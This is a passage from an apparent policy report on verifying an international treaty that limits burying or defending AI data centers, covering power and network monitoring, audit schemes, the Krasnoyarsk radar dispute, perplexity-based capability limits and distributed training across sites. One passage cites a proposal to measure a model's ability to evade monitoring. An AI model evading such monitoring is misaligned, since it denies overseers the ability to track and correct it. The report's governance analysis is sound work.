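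Measurements could show whether a site's activity matches its declared purpose. Chips in a pretraining run speed up and pause together, so the site's power use swings in a regular pattern, while power use for inference rises and falls with customers' daily demand. A meter on the power supply or a tap on the network could detect these patterns without revealing the model. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work by power readings if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. The state could smooth out the swings with batteries or pointless calculations. They think the method might work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then learn what power pattern each kind of work produces on that hardware.

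Verifiers could check what a job really was by repeating a sample of it. They would choose a stretch of the register at random, take the saved weights and data from its starting point, run the same code and compare the results. But the rerun needs a cluster that both sides trust, so that neither can steal the model or falsify the result, and nobody has built one. Identical calculations on AI chips can also give slightly different answers, because the order of the operations varies. And an operator might write code or data that passes a partial rerun while hiding its real purpose. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open research problem.

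Another approach is to make some kinds of training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links to the outside. If each chip were an H100 producing 1,000 tokens a second, the whole set would send out only about half a megabyte of text per second, so a cap of one megabyte per second would still let the set serve customers. An update to a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, is two terabytes and would take 23 days to send under that cap. Training methods that exchange updates rarely and compress them fourfold would still need almost six days for each exchange.

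These limits require only small changes to existing technology and no access to code. They would also slow reinforcement learning, since new weights would take weeks to arrive. But developers can store a small adjustment to a model in a separate file of perhaps one gigabyte, which would pass through in 17 minutes. Companies that serve images or video would need a higher cap, which would also make cheating easier. Research agents need only text, so the limits would hardly affect them.

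| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Number of chips, type of cabling, removals | Usable now, given access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about the work | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Power and network measurements | Whether activity fits the register | Sensors and analysis need development |
| Reruns of sampled work | Whether a job was what the owner declared | Needs a mutually trusted cluster |
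| Limits on links | That sets of chips are not jointly training a large model | Needs minor changes to existing hardware |
| Security features in the chips | What code each chip ran | Serious security problems remain |

The most optimistic timetable for a complete system is a few years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their plan combines simple monitoring hardware in each data center with one "mutually verified" data center, where both sides have checked the machines and can run tests on secret material. Encouragingly, they assume the worst about several things, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of a secure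 processor attached to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test.

Five years is long enough that an owner could declare a site harmless on the day the treaty took effect and finish burying it before anyone could check the declaration properly. If the site then failed the check, inspectors could stop the work inside but could not undo the burial. The parties could avoid this by refusing to exempt any site until there was a way to check it.

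### The Glass Perimeter

The Glass Perimeter, a recent proposal that builds on a draft by Naci Cankaya, is designed to work without chips that both sides trust. It starts from the observation that governments may accept physical inspection but will always suspect each other's electronics. Data would therefore cross between the two sides' machines only as light. Every fiber that enters or leaves the building would pass through an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that copies the signal and cannot alter it.

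A small computer belonging to the verifying country would calculate a hash of each answer that leaves the site. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone changes the answer. The computer would send home only the fingerprint, a serial number and a signature, and the operator could inspect this message before it left to make sure it carried no secrets. Later, the verifying country would ask to audit some of the answers. The operator would bring the model and the original question into a sealed room on the site, where computers from both countries would repeat the calculation. If the fingerprint matched and the content was within the rules, only a signed verdict would leave the room.

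The number of audits needed does not depend on the size of the site. If a share *p* of the answers breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random audits all miss them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 clean audits give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the answers break the rules, and 10,000 clean audits lower that bound to 0.03 percent.

That is a strong result about answers, but a training run may go on for months without producing any. Verifiers would still have to show that the audited answers explain all the computing the site did, which again requires compute accounting. The scheme was designed for inference, and applying it to training would be much harder. In an ordinary large run, every machine depends on every other, so an audit might occupy the whole data center while it repeated the work done since the last saved copy.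 Training methods that let groups of machines work separately for long periods might allow audits of one group at a time, if the results were exactly reproducible. The scheme is at an early stage, though most of the remaining work is engineering.

The auditing computer can read the sampled answers, which may be the scheme's most useful feature for an exemption from the hardening limit. It could detect that a supposed customer service site was writing code for training models. The parties would then have to decide how much of this code to allow, because cloud companies help thousands of ordinary programmers with similar code.

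### The ABM Treaty's exemption for radars

Arms control agreements have often classified objects by their purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with toxic chemicals. A Soviet radar station is the best precedent for a large building whose use is disputed.

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty worried about powerful radars because these took years to build, whereas a country could add interceptor missiles much faster. A country with enough radars in place would be most of the way to a forbidden national defense. In Agreed Statement F, in the text that the Federation of American Scientists hosts, the parties promised not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, with a "potential" above three million. They defined the measure precisely:

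potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square meters

A radar that emitted 100,000 watts from an antenna of 30 square meters would be exactly at the limit. The statement allowed larger radars at the permitted missile defense sites and test ranges. It also allowed them for early warning of a missile attack, but Article VI required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward. From there it could detect incoming missiles, but it was poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior and was easy to attack. The limit did not apply to radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" or for verifying treaties, which could be built anywhere.

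In July 1983 an American satellite found a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that construction had been under way for several years and that American analysts dated the planning to at least five years before. *RADAR SITE IN SIBERIA MOST CRITICAL PACT BREACH*, a press article from the time, put the site about 600 miles inside the Soviet border. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that the border was almost 3,000 miles away to the northeast, the direction the radar faced. As an early-warning radar, it was plainly illegal at that location.

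The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking space objects, a purpose the treaty permitted regardless of a radar's size or location. The American rebuttal relied on the radar's design, which, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, suited space tracking poorly and was essentially the same as that of radars the Soviets acknowledged were for early warning. The station would also have closed the last gap in Soviet coverage against missiles. Soviet officials later attributed the choice of site largely to the much higher cost of building in the far north.

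A Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, countered that the United States had put a new phased-array radar into service at Thule, in Greenland, outside its own territory. The Americans considered this a permitted modernization of an older station. Each government could accuse the other of stretching an exception, and neither could prove its case to the other.

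The Soviets stopped construction in October 1987. The following July they offered to dismantle the station if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, but they still insisted that it was a space radar (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which gave American instructions for that year's treaty review, made dismantling a main goal. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze then proposed to turn the station into a center for work in space. The government handed it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but the United States still demanded its complete destruction (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*).

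In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev promised President Bush to take the station down without conditions. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). American officials saw evidence of dismantling only in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990), almost seven years after the station's discovery.

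The exemption for space tracking let the Soviet Union make a claim that photographs could not disprove, because the purpose of an unfinished radar exists only in its owner's plans. The formula for potential did not settle the matter either, since everyone agreed that the radar was over the limit. The siting rule was much more useful, because a satellite could show where the station stood and which way it faced years before anyone switched it on. But the rule applied only to early-warning radars, so the Soviets could escape it by calling the station a space-tracking radar. If the treaty had required every large radar to stand on the border and face outward, whatever its purpose, the argument could have ended in 1983. That requirement would have hampered genuine space-tracking radars, since some of them need other locations.

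An AI treaty could make a similar trade with less harm. It could require every data center above the size threshold to stand above ground, with its cooling equipment in the open and no missile defenses of its own. Companies already build nearly all their largest sites this way, so few honest operators would have to change their plans. It would then not matter whether the owner of a buried hall said it was for inference. If the parties still wanted exemptions for some purposes, they could require the owner to obtain one before digging, so that delay would hurt the party asking for the exception and not the other side, as it did at Krasnoyarsk.

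The attempt to save the radar by giving it to scientists also shows how a government could try to evade a limit on AI facilities. It could transfer a bunker full of AI chips to a national university and declare it a climate research center without changing any of the machines. A treaty should therefore ignore what type of owner a site has.

The outcome owed more to American leverage than to verification. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, and Washington had made dismantling a condition for it. A state with the same evidence but nothing to offer might not have changed the outcome.

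### Military users and sites that refuse inspection

A site may not have a single purpose to declare. Large cloud companies sell to both civilian and military customers. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. One campus may therefore host a shop's website, a laboratory's training cluster and a military planning system, and the share of computing each one uses may change from week to week.

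A rule based on a site's main use would be easy to exploit. On a campus with a million H100-equivalents, a frontier project with 100,000 would use only a tenth of the capacity, so the owner could truthfully call the campus commercial, even though the project alone would reach the threshold proposed in earlier sections. If purpose counts at all, coverage should depend on the number of chips available for frontier development, not their percentage of the site's total. Because an operator can take chips from customers within hours, that number is usually close to the total.

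Military use alone is a poor test for whether a treaty should cover a site. An army's logistics software does not threaten the balance of power as superintelligence might, and a consumer company could build superintelligence with no military customer. Covering every site with a military user would bring in many small, ordinary data centers. Exempting military sites instead would create the same loophole as the British bill's exclusion for secret government data.

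Classified sites are the harder case, because their owners will refuse to open the registers. Harack and colleagues call this the tradeoff between transparency and security and treat it as the central political obstacle to some agreements. They assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. They again propose the mutually verified data center, which would confirm that secret work complied with the rules without revealing it to the other side, but few generals would trust such a system in its first years.

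Baker and colleagues point out that a party's refusal to cooperate with inspectors can count against it, as in nuclear nonproliferation. The treaty could make refusal itself a violation, or let the other side presume that the site was breaking the rules. For a limit on hardening, a milder consequence would usually be enough. A state could refuse inspection of a large site to protect its secrets, but the site would then count as covered, and the state would have to leave it above ground and undefended.

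This still leaves command posts and intelligence centers that states have kept buried for decades and will not move. The parties could let them stay underground if their total power and cooling capacity remained below a fixed limit, such as 10 megawatts. On the earlier figures, that is enough for about 15,000 to 32,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, well short of 100,000. Inspectors could check the limit at the power lines and cooling outlets without seeing a computer. The treaty would also need to cap the number of such sites and lower the power limit as chips improved. An intelligence agency might still object that a secret site's power supply reveals something about its work, but checking it is far less intrusive than reading the job register.

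### Judging a site by its model

If neither the owner's word nor the type of computing is reliable, the parties could cover any site that trained a model above a certain level of capability. Until recently, this idea lacked an agreed measure. On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed one for use among AI companies.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives each correct token a probability *q*, then

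loss = average of −ln(*q*), and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models. These must be losses, because perplexity cannot fall below 1. If they use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.2. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better, for instance with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. He has not said where the first limit should be. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg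 Brockman, then called in general terms for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网科技's Chinese account of the reply, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), reports that GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.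 Kaplan also thinks that developers could raise a model's measured loss at almost no cost without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them toward reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

The size of the first problem is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If so, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

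Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The models divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic's use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other uses 1,800, its loss per token is 0.65, and it would seem to have crossed Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the parties would still have to agree on a secret test text that neither had trained on. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely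 capable and still score badly on ordinary text.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be good but that other ways of slowing development would be better. Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Together, these measures are much closer to what MAIM's supporters fear than a chip count is.

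However, every version comes too late to be a test for buildings, as a FLOP total does, because a model has no score until somebody has trained it. The score also belongs to the model, which the developer can copy to another site overnight. If coverage followed the model, a data center in Ohio could become a covered facility because its customer had downloaded new weights, and an operator with reinforced walls would be in breach without having changed the building.

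Capability could still affect which owners receive exemptions. Once a developer had produced a model that scored above an agreed threshold, all its large sites could lose any exemption for inference, including sites under construction and sites it rented from others. The parties would then judge the developer's record, which changes slowly, instead of guessing what a particular hall will do. The rule would easily cover OpenAI or Anthropic, since both publish capability measurements and sell their models to the public. A government laboratory that kept its best model secret would report no score, so the limit would have to cover its sites because of their size.

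## What counts as one facility when a project runs across several sites?

If inspectors add together neighboring halls that share an owner or a customer, a developer cannot escape a threshold by dividing a campus on paper, but it can still do so by putting half its chips in another state. Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, and Microsoft built them to work as one machine. Any threshold, in chips or in megawatts, therefore needs a rule about which chips to add together before comparing the total with the limit.

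### Five ways to count

A building is the easiest unit to see and the one a state would bury, but the largest AI clusters no longer fit in one building. Microsoft runs three buildings on its 315-acre Wisconsin campus as a single supercomputer (Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*). If each building held a third of the chips, counting each as a separate facility would understate the supercomputer's size by a factor of three.

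Counting by campus corrects this, and satellites can usually see where a campus ends. It still treats Wisconsin and Atlanta as unrelated.

A networked cluster is all the chips that can work on the same job, wherever they are. Defining a facility this way would join the two Fairwater campuses, but it can easily cover too much. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the Fairwater network also connects to older AI supercomputers and the company's other data centers around the world. An inspector who included every connected site would have to treat Microsoft's whole cloud as one facility.

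Counting by operator needs no engineering, since inspectors only add up the sites one company runs. But it groups unrelated sites together, and it misses a developer that rents from several cloud companies and stays below the threshold at each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. It can also be unclear who the operator is. In October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFiber began selling two data centers 83 km apart as a single cluster. The buildings are QTS data centers and the fiber between them is Zayo's, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Each of the three companies could say another one operates the cluster.

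The project, meaning all the computing power available to one development effort, is the unit closest to what rivals fear. But it can be identified only from contracts and job records, and one campus may serve several projects. Fairwater's users, for example, include OpenAI, Microsoft's superintelligence team and Microsoft's Copilot products.

### Ten linked sites of nine megawatts

If the treaty covered only facilities above 10 megawatts, a state could build ten 9-megawatt data halls several kilometers apart, link them with fiber and train one model on all of them. A state might well try this because 10 megawatts, though a low limit for commercial sites, is also the suggested ceiling for old command posts that stay underground.

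| Unit | What inspectors add together | Result for the ten halls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Chips under one roof | 9 MW each, none covered | Developers can split a project among buildings |
| Campus | Buildings on adjoining land | 9 MW each, none covered | Misses distant sites that work together |
| Networked cluster | Sites that can work on one job | 90 MW, all covered | Can take in a whole cloud network |
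| Operator | Sites that one company runs | 90 MW with one operator, 9 MW each with ten | Shell companies and rented chips |
| Project | Sites that serve one development effort | 90 MW, if inspectors can prove the link | Depends on private records |

With Nvidia's GB200 racks, which each draw 120 kilowatts and provide 180 H100-equivalents, a hall would hold 75 racks, or 13,500 H100-equivalents. One hall would need almost five years to complete a leading training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. All ten halls together have 135,000 H100-equivalents and would need less than six months if linking them caused no loss of efficiency, or about seven months if they lost a fifth of their efficiency. If inspectors counted each building as a separate facility, the state could lawfully bury a project larger than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which the full limit might reasonably start.

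### Why distance slows training

In ordinary training, groups of chips process different parts of the data. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow connection holds up the entire job while the other chips sit idle. A long connection can be slow in two ways.

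Delay is one constraint on splitting a training run across sites. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fiber, so a signal between Atlanta and Wisconsin needs at least 11 milliseconds for the round trip. A large model does not fit on one chip, so neighboring chips hold parts of the same layer and may have to exchange results hundreds of times in each step. At that distance, 400 exchanges would add about 4.4 seconds to each step. These chips therefore have to stay close together, and Microsoft gave the Fairwater buildings two stories to shorten the cables. But groups of chips at different sites combine their updates only once per step, and a delay of 11 milliseconds hardly matters in a step that lasts several seconds.

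The other limit is how fast the link can carry data. Each update to a trillion-weight model is two terabytes. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) puts the capacity of the WhiteFiber link at 136 terabits per second, enough to send the update in about an eighth of a second. A link of 25 gigabits per second would need almost 11 minutes, and a household connection of 100 megabits per second about 44 hours. If each step takes ten seconds to compute, chips joined by the 25-gigabit link would be idle more than 98 percent of the time. Developers can solve this by laying a great deal of fiber or by exchanging updates less often.

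### How far training across sites has come

The largest laboratories have mostly chosen fiber to link their sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. Microsoft has put 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber into the network linking its AI sites, and it expects linked campuses to finish jobs in weeks that used to take months. It says it is spreading out because no single place offers enough land and power. Neither of Microsoft's accounts gives the size of a training run across both campuses or the efficiency lost, so they are better evidence of what the company has built than of how well it works.

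Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks to join data centers across regions. Companies still use very large clusters, though. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster Meta relied on for its Muse models.

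A project's sites could become much more dispersed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who considered a design with 23 large data centers and 4,800 km of fiber, drawing 10 gigawatts in total. They judged it technically feasible, though nobody has built it.

Low-communication training, the other approach, needs far less fiber. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model independently for many steps. The sites then send in the changes to their weights, a coordinating program averages them, and every site continues from the result. If sites exchange updates every hundred steps, the 25-gigabit link has about 1,000 seconds to send an update that takes 640 seconds, and the chips can keep working during the transfer. Compressing the updates shortens the transfer.

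*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that doesn't require sites to wait for each other. A coordinating program accepts updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more influence to groups that have processed more data. Models of up to 9 billion weights, trained by eight such groups, did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained models, and their training used roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The table lists three training runs over long distances.

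| Run | Weights | Connection | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Sites across the United States | Chip utilization fell from 43 to 41.4 percent |
| Google test of Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions, 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Quality matched training in one data center |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | Internet | Chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing |

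The figures for INTELLECT-1 come from Clark (2024), in *Import AI 393*, the figures for Google's test from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and the figures for Covenant-72B from Rahman. Rahman calls Covenant-72B the largest published run of its kind, but at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP it was far below the frontier. No published result shows that low-communication training works at frontier scale.

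Using a simulator, Rahman estimates that two small sites on a 100-megabit connection keep about 80 percent of their useful computing power, but that several hundred may keep only 15 percent. The loss occurs mainly because the copies of the model drift apart and their average is worse than any single copy would suggest. The simulator's formulas come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, so the figures for hundreds of sites are uncertain. A state that linked ten large halls would stay within the tested number of copies, though with much larger models, and could afford good fiber, so the loss of efficiency is unlikely to deter it.

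### How draft agreements add sites together

Executive Order 14110 counted chips together only if they were in the same data center, and the proposed rule to implement it also required links of more than 300 gigabits per second between the chips. A company with two campuses would have had a separate total for each.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further by also counting distant chips as one covered chip cluster if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if an operator networks them to work on a job together. Its drafters chose 25 gigabits because AI servers normally use faster links and hardly anyone outside a data center has one that fast. But the four regions in Google's test had only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them, so they would count as one cluster only under the condition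 about working together.

That condition is hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an operator could keep many clusters below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and, if inspectors found one, deny that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI's researchers responded by adding a memory limit, so a cluster now also counts if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s.

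Memory matters because, in the simplest form of low-communication training, every site must hold a complete copy of the model. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, so a cluster of them could stay under the speed limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. According to Rahman, the new test lowers the size of the largest model that fits in one unregistered cluster from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer could still divide a larger model among several clusters, but the clusters would then have to exchange data much more often.

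The test makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. Both of MIRI's accounts estimate that an evader would need about five times as many clusters. The April post says the cost nearly doubles, while Rahman's May paper estimates an increase of about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The post refers to "frontier-scale models", so the two cost estimates may describe runs of different sizes. The number of clusters probably matters more than the cost, because each extra cluster needs a building, a power supply and people who know about it.

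A memory test would add little to a limit on hardening. A 9-megawatt hall full of GB200 racks has about a million gigabytes of memory, many times what a trillion-weight model needs during training. Scaling the test up to match a computing limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would give a memory limit of eight million gigabytes, and a site with GB200 racks would reach both limits at about the same size. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has much more memory for its speed than the GB200 racks do. On the specifications that Rahman lists, a site built from it would cross the memory limit at about 38,000 H100-equivalents, so the test would cover much smaller sites in China than in America, and China would have good reason to refuse it.

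### A counting rule for a limit on hardening

The treaty can measure size across a whole network and apply the limit to each building in it. Inspectors could add up the network's chips and then require every building to stay above ground and without missile defenses. If the limit applied to the network as a whole, a state could argue that a rule about burial cannot cover it because a network has no roof or depth.

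Link speed is a poor test of whether two sites count as one facility. WhiteFiber's connection uses only 12 strands of fiber, and each carries more than 11 terabits per second. That is hundreds of times the 25 gigabits per second in MIRI's definition, so nearly any two modern data centers could meet it. Waiting for proof that two sites have trained a model together would take too long, because the state would already have finished the bunkers.

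A better rule would presume that large sites belong together. Two campuses could count as one facility if each had at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, or the power and cooling for them, and the same company operated both or the same developer had rights to use both. A company that wanted the campuses counted separately could accept a monitored cap on the data passing between them. The ten halls in the example would count as one facility even if ten shell companies owned them, as long as the contracts showed a common user. The rule would also cover most of the big cloud companies' large AI sites, but these companies already build on the surface and could still add drone defenses and strengthen walls up to the permitted level.

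Small sites are the remaining gap. A state could bury twelve halls with 9,000 H100-equivalents each, more than 100,000 in all, and keep every hall below the minimum. If the minimum were lowered to 1,000, the state would need over a hundred halls to do the same, but inspectors would have to examine many more commercial sites.

The gap matters less than it would under a cap on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that large training runs will stay in a few large data centers as long as no agreement restricts frontier development. A state would then have little reason to spread its chips across many sites, except to gain the right to bury or defend them.

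### Backup for customers or spare for a project?

Scattered sites may also serve as backups for one another. A second cloud region that serves only as a backup for customers might need a few thousand AI chips to run finished models. With 3,000 H100-equivalents, it would take about 21 years to complete a leading training run, so it would not be a useful backup for a strategic project. The difficult cases are regions with tens of thousands of AI chips, which could serve customers while also being able to take over a training run if needed.

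Idle AI chips are the most obvious sign that a region is a spare, since few companies would pay for a large reserve. Inspectors would have to allow for new halls that don't have tenants yet, but they could set a time limit, such as six months. But a busy region may also be a spare. WEKA distinguishes failover, in which a second site takes over when the first fails, from an "active/active" arrangement, in which both work all the time. A training run spread over ten equal sites has no idle chips, and if a rival destroys one site, the run can continue at about nine-tenths of its former speed.

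Douillard and colleagues tested how well training survives hardware failures rather than sabotage. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With ordinary training that could shrink and grow around the failures, the cluster spent 58 percent of its time on useful work. With the chips split into eight independent groups, it spent 88 percent, and the run as a whole never stopped. In another experiment, they temporarily increased the number of groups from four to sixteen. The model was just as good, and the run took 62 percent of the original time. These models had only 5 billion and 2 billion weights, and the team used thousands of physical chips, not millions. Still, the second result suggests that a developer could add another region's chips to a training run without restarting it.

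Copies of the model's weights are a weaker marker, because every region that serves the model to customers has them. To resume a training run, the developer also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which can bring the total to 12 terabytes or more for a trillion-weight model. A region that only serves customers has no use for these averages. If inspectors found new copies of them arriving every hour at a site with 50,000 AI chips, they would have reason to suspect that the site was a spare for the training run. But the files fit on a few drives, and an operator could hide them or send them only after an attack.

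The time needed to resume training is the most informative marker because it measures what a rival would gain by disabling the main site. If both sites already train the model together, losing the main site barely pauses the run. If the second region has enough chips, a fast internal network and the necessary files, the operator might need hours or days to move customers off and restart. If it has the chips but only ordinary links between the servers, rewiring could take months. Inspectors should estimate this time from the equipment rather than from a drill, which an operator could easily slow down.

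The parties could count a second region as a strategic spare if it could continue a frontier run within an agreed time limit, such as 30 days, after the loss of the main site. Otherwise, it would count as a customer backup. A ban on all spares would catch large cloud companies, so it would be more practical to treat each spare as part of the covered facility and require it to stay above ground and undefended. The ban could then apply only to large reserves that stay idle beyond the time limit.

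Under this rule, a rival could reach every site but might still struggle to stop the project. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that spreading a run across clusters makes it harder both to detect and to shut down. Disabling ten exposed sites takes ten successful attacks, perhaps in several provinces, and the state under attack is more likely to treat ten attacks than one as the start of a war. The parties could cap the number of large sites per project, but companies are spreading out because single locations cannot supply enough power, and neither government is likely to make them stop.

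## How would the definition reach sites that nobody declares?

Rules for counting chips across several sites assume that inspectors already have a list of sites, but a ban on concealment matters most for sites missing from that list. If the ban covered only declared facilities, a state could hide a data center, leave it off the list, and argue that the ban did not apply to it. Coverage therefore has to depend on what a site contains, or has the power and cooling to contain, whether or not anyone has reported it.

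That solves the legal problem, but the other party still has to find the site and prove how large it is. A treaty would probably need to require declarations, presume that an undeclared site is a violation, and give each party a right to inspect places it suspects.

### Declaring, presuming and inspecting

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the most detailed duty to declare. Within 120 days, each party would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitoring would reach clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth.

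For a limit on hardening, the date when the duty to declare begins matters as much as the size threshold. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about it only days earlier. The agency's older rule required a state to report a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and its newer rule required a report as soon as the state decided to build. Iran had accepted the newer rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the older one, so it could claim that building without telling the agency had been lawful. The agency rejected that claim, but the plant was already inside the mountain. If the duty to declare an AI facility began when the chips arrived, it would invite the same argument, so it should begin with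 the decision to build.

A presumption deals with owners who ignore the duty to declare. In the draft treaty, AI development that is unauthorized and exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A limit on hardening could more simply presume that any undeclared site with the power and cooling for more than 10,000 H100-equivalents breaches the treaty, unless the state shows that the site holds something else. The accuser would then have to prove only the size of the hall, not its purpose. Photographs could not establish the purpose of the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

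Sites kept secret for reasons unrelated to the treaty could look like cheating. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the data company Cleanview, describes American projects that operate under obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. A private operator might also hide a site from its own government to avoid taxes or export rules. The parties could allow a late declaration for a privately owned site on the surface, perhaps within 30 days of a question from the other side. They should not allow one for a buried hall, because an operator that buries 10 megawatts of computers does so deliberately.

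Inspections can settle questions that images leave open. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on another party's territory. The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows this idea and would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect it. Officials from another party could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A day's notice is short enough because an operator could not remove all the evidence in that time. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, and even if the operator emptied the racks overnight, the transformers, the cooling plant and the rock overhead would remain.

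The draft's voting rule is a serious flaw, however. Each inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A council of two rivals has no neutral majority, so the country suspected of a violation should have no vote on whether to inspect it.

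Even a strong right to demand inspections may go unused. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although governments accused one another of violations. A request exposes the accuser's intelligence sources and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. A yearly quota of visits that require no accusation would be easier to use.

A state can also refuse an inspection. In 1993, after member states supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium production, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never saw the sites, but other governments learned a lot from the refusal.

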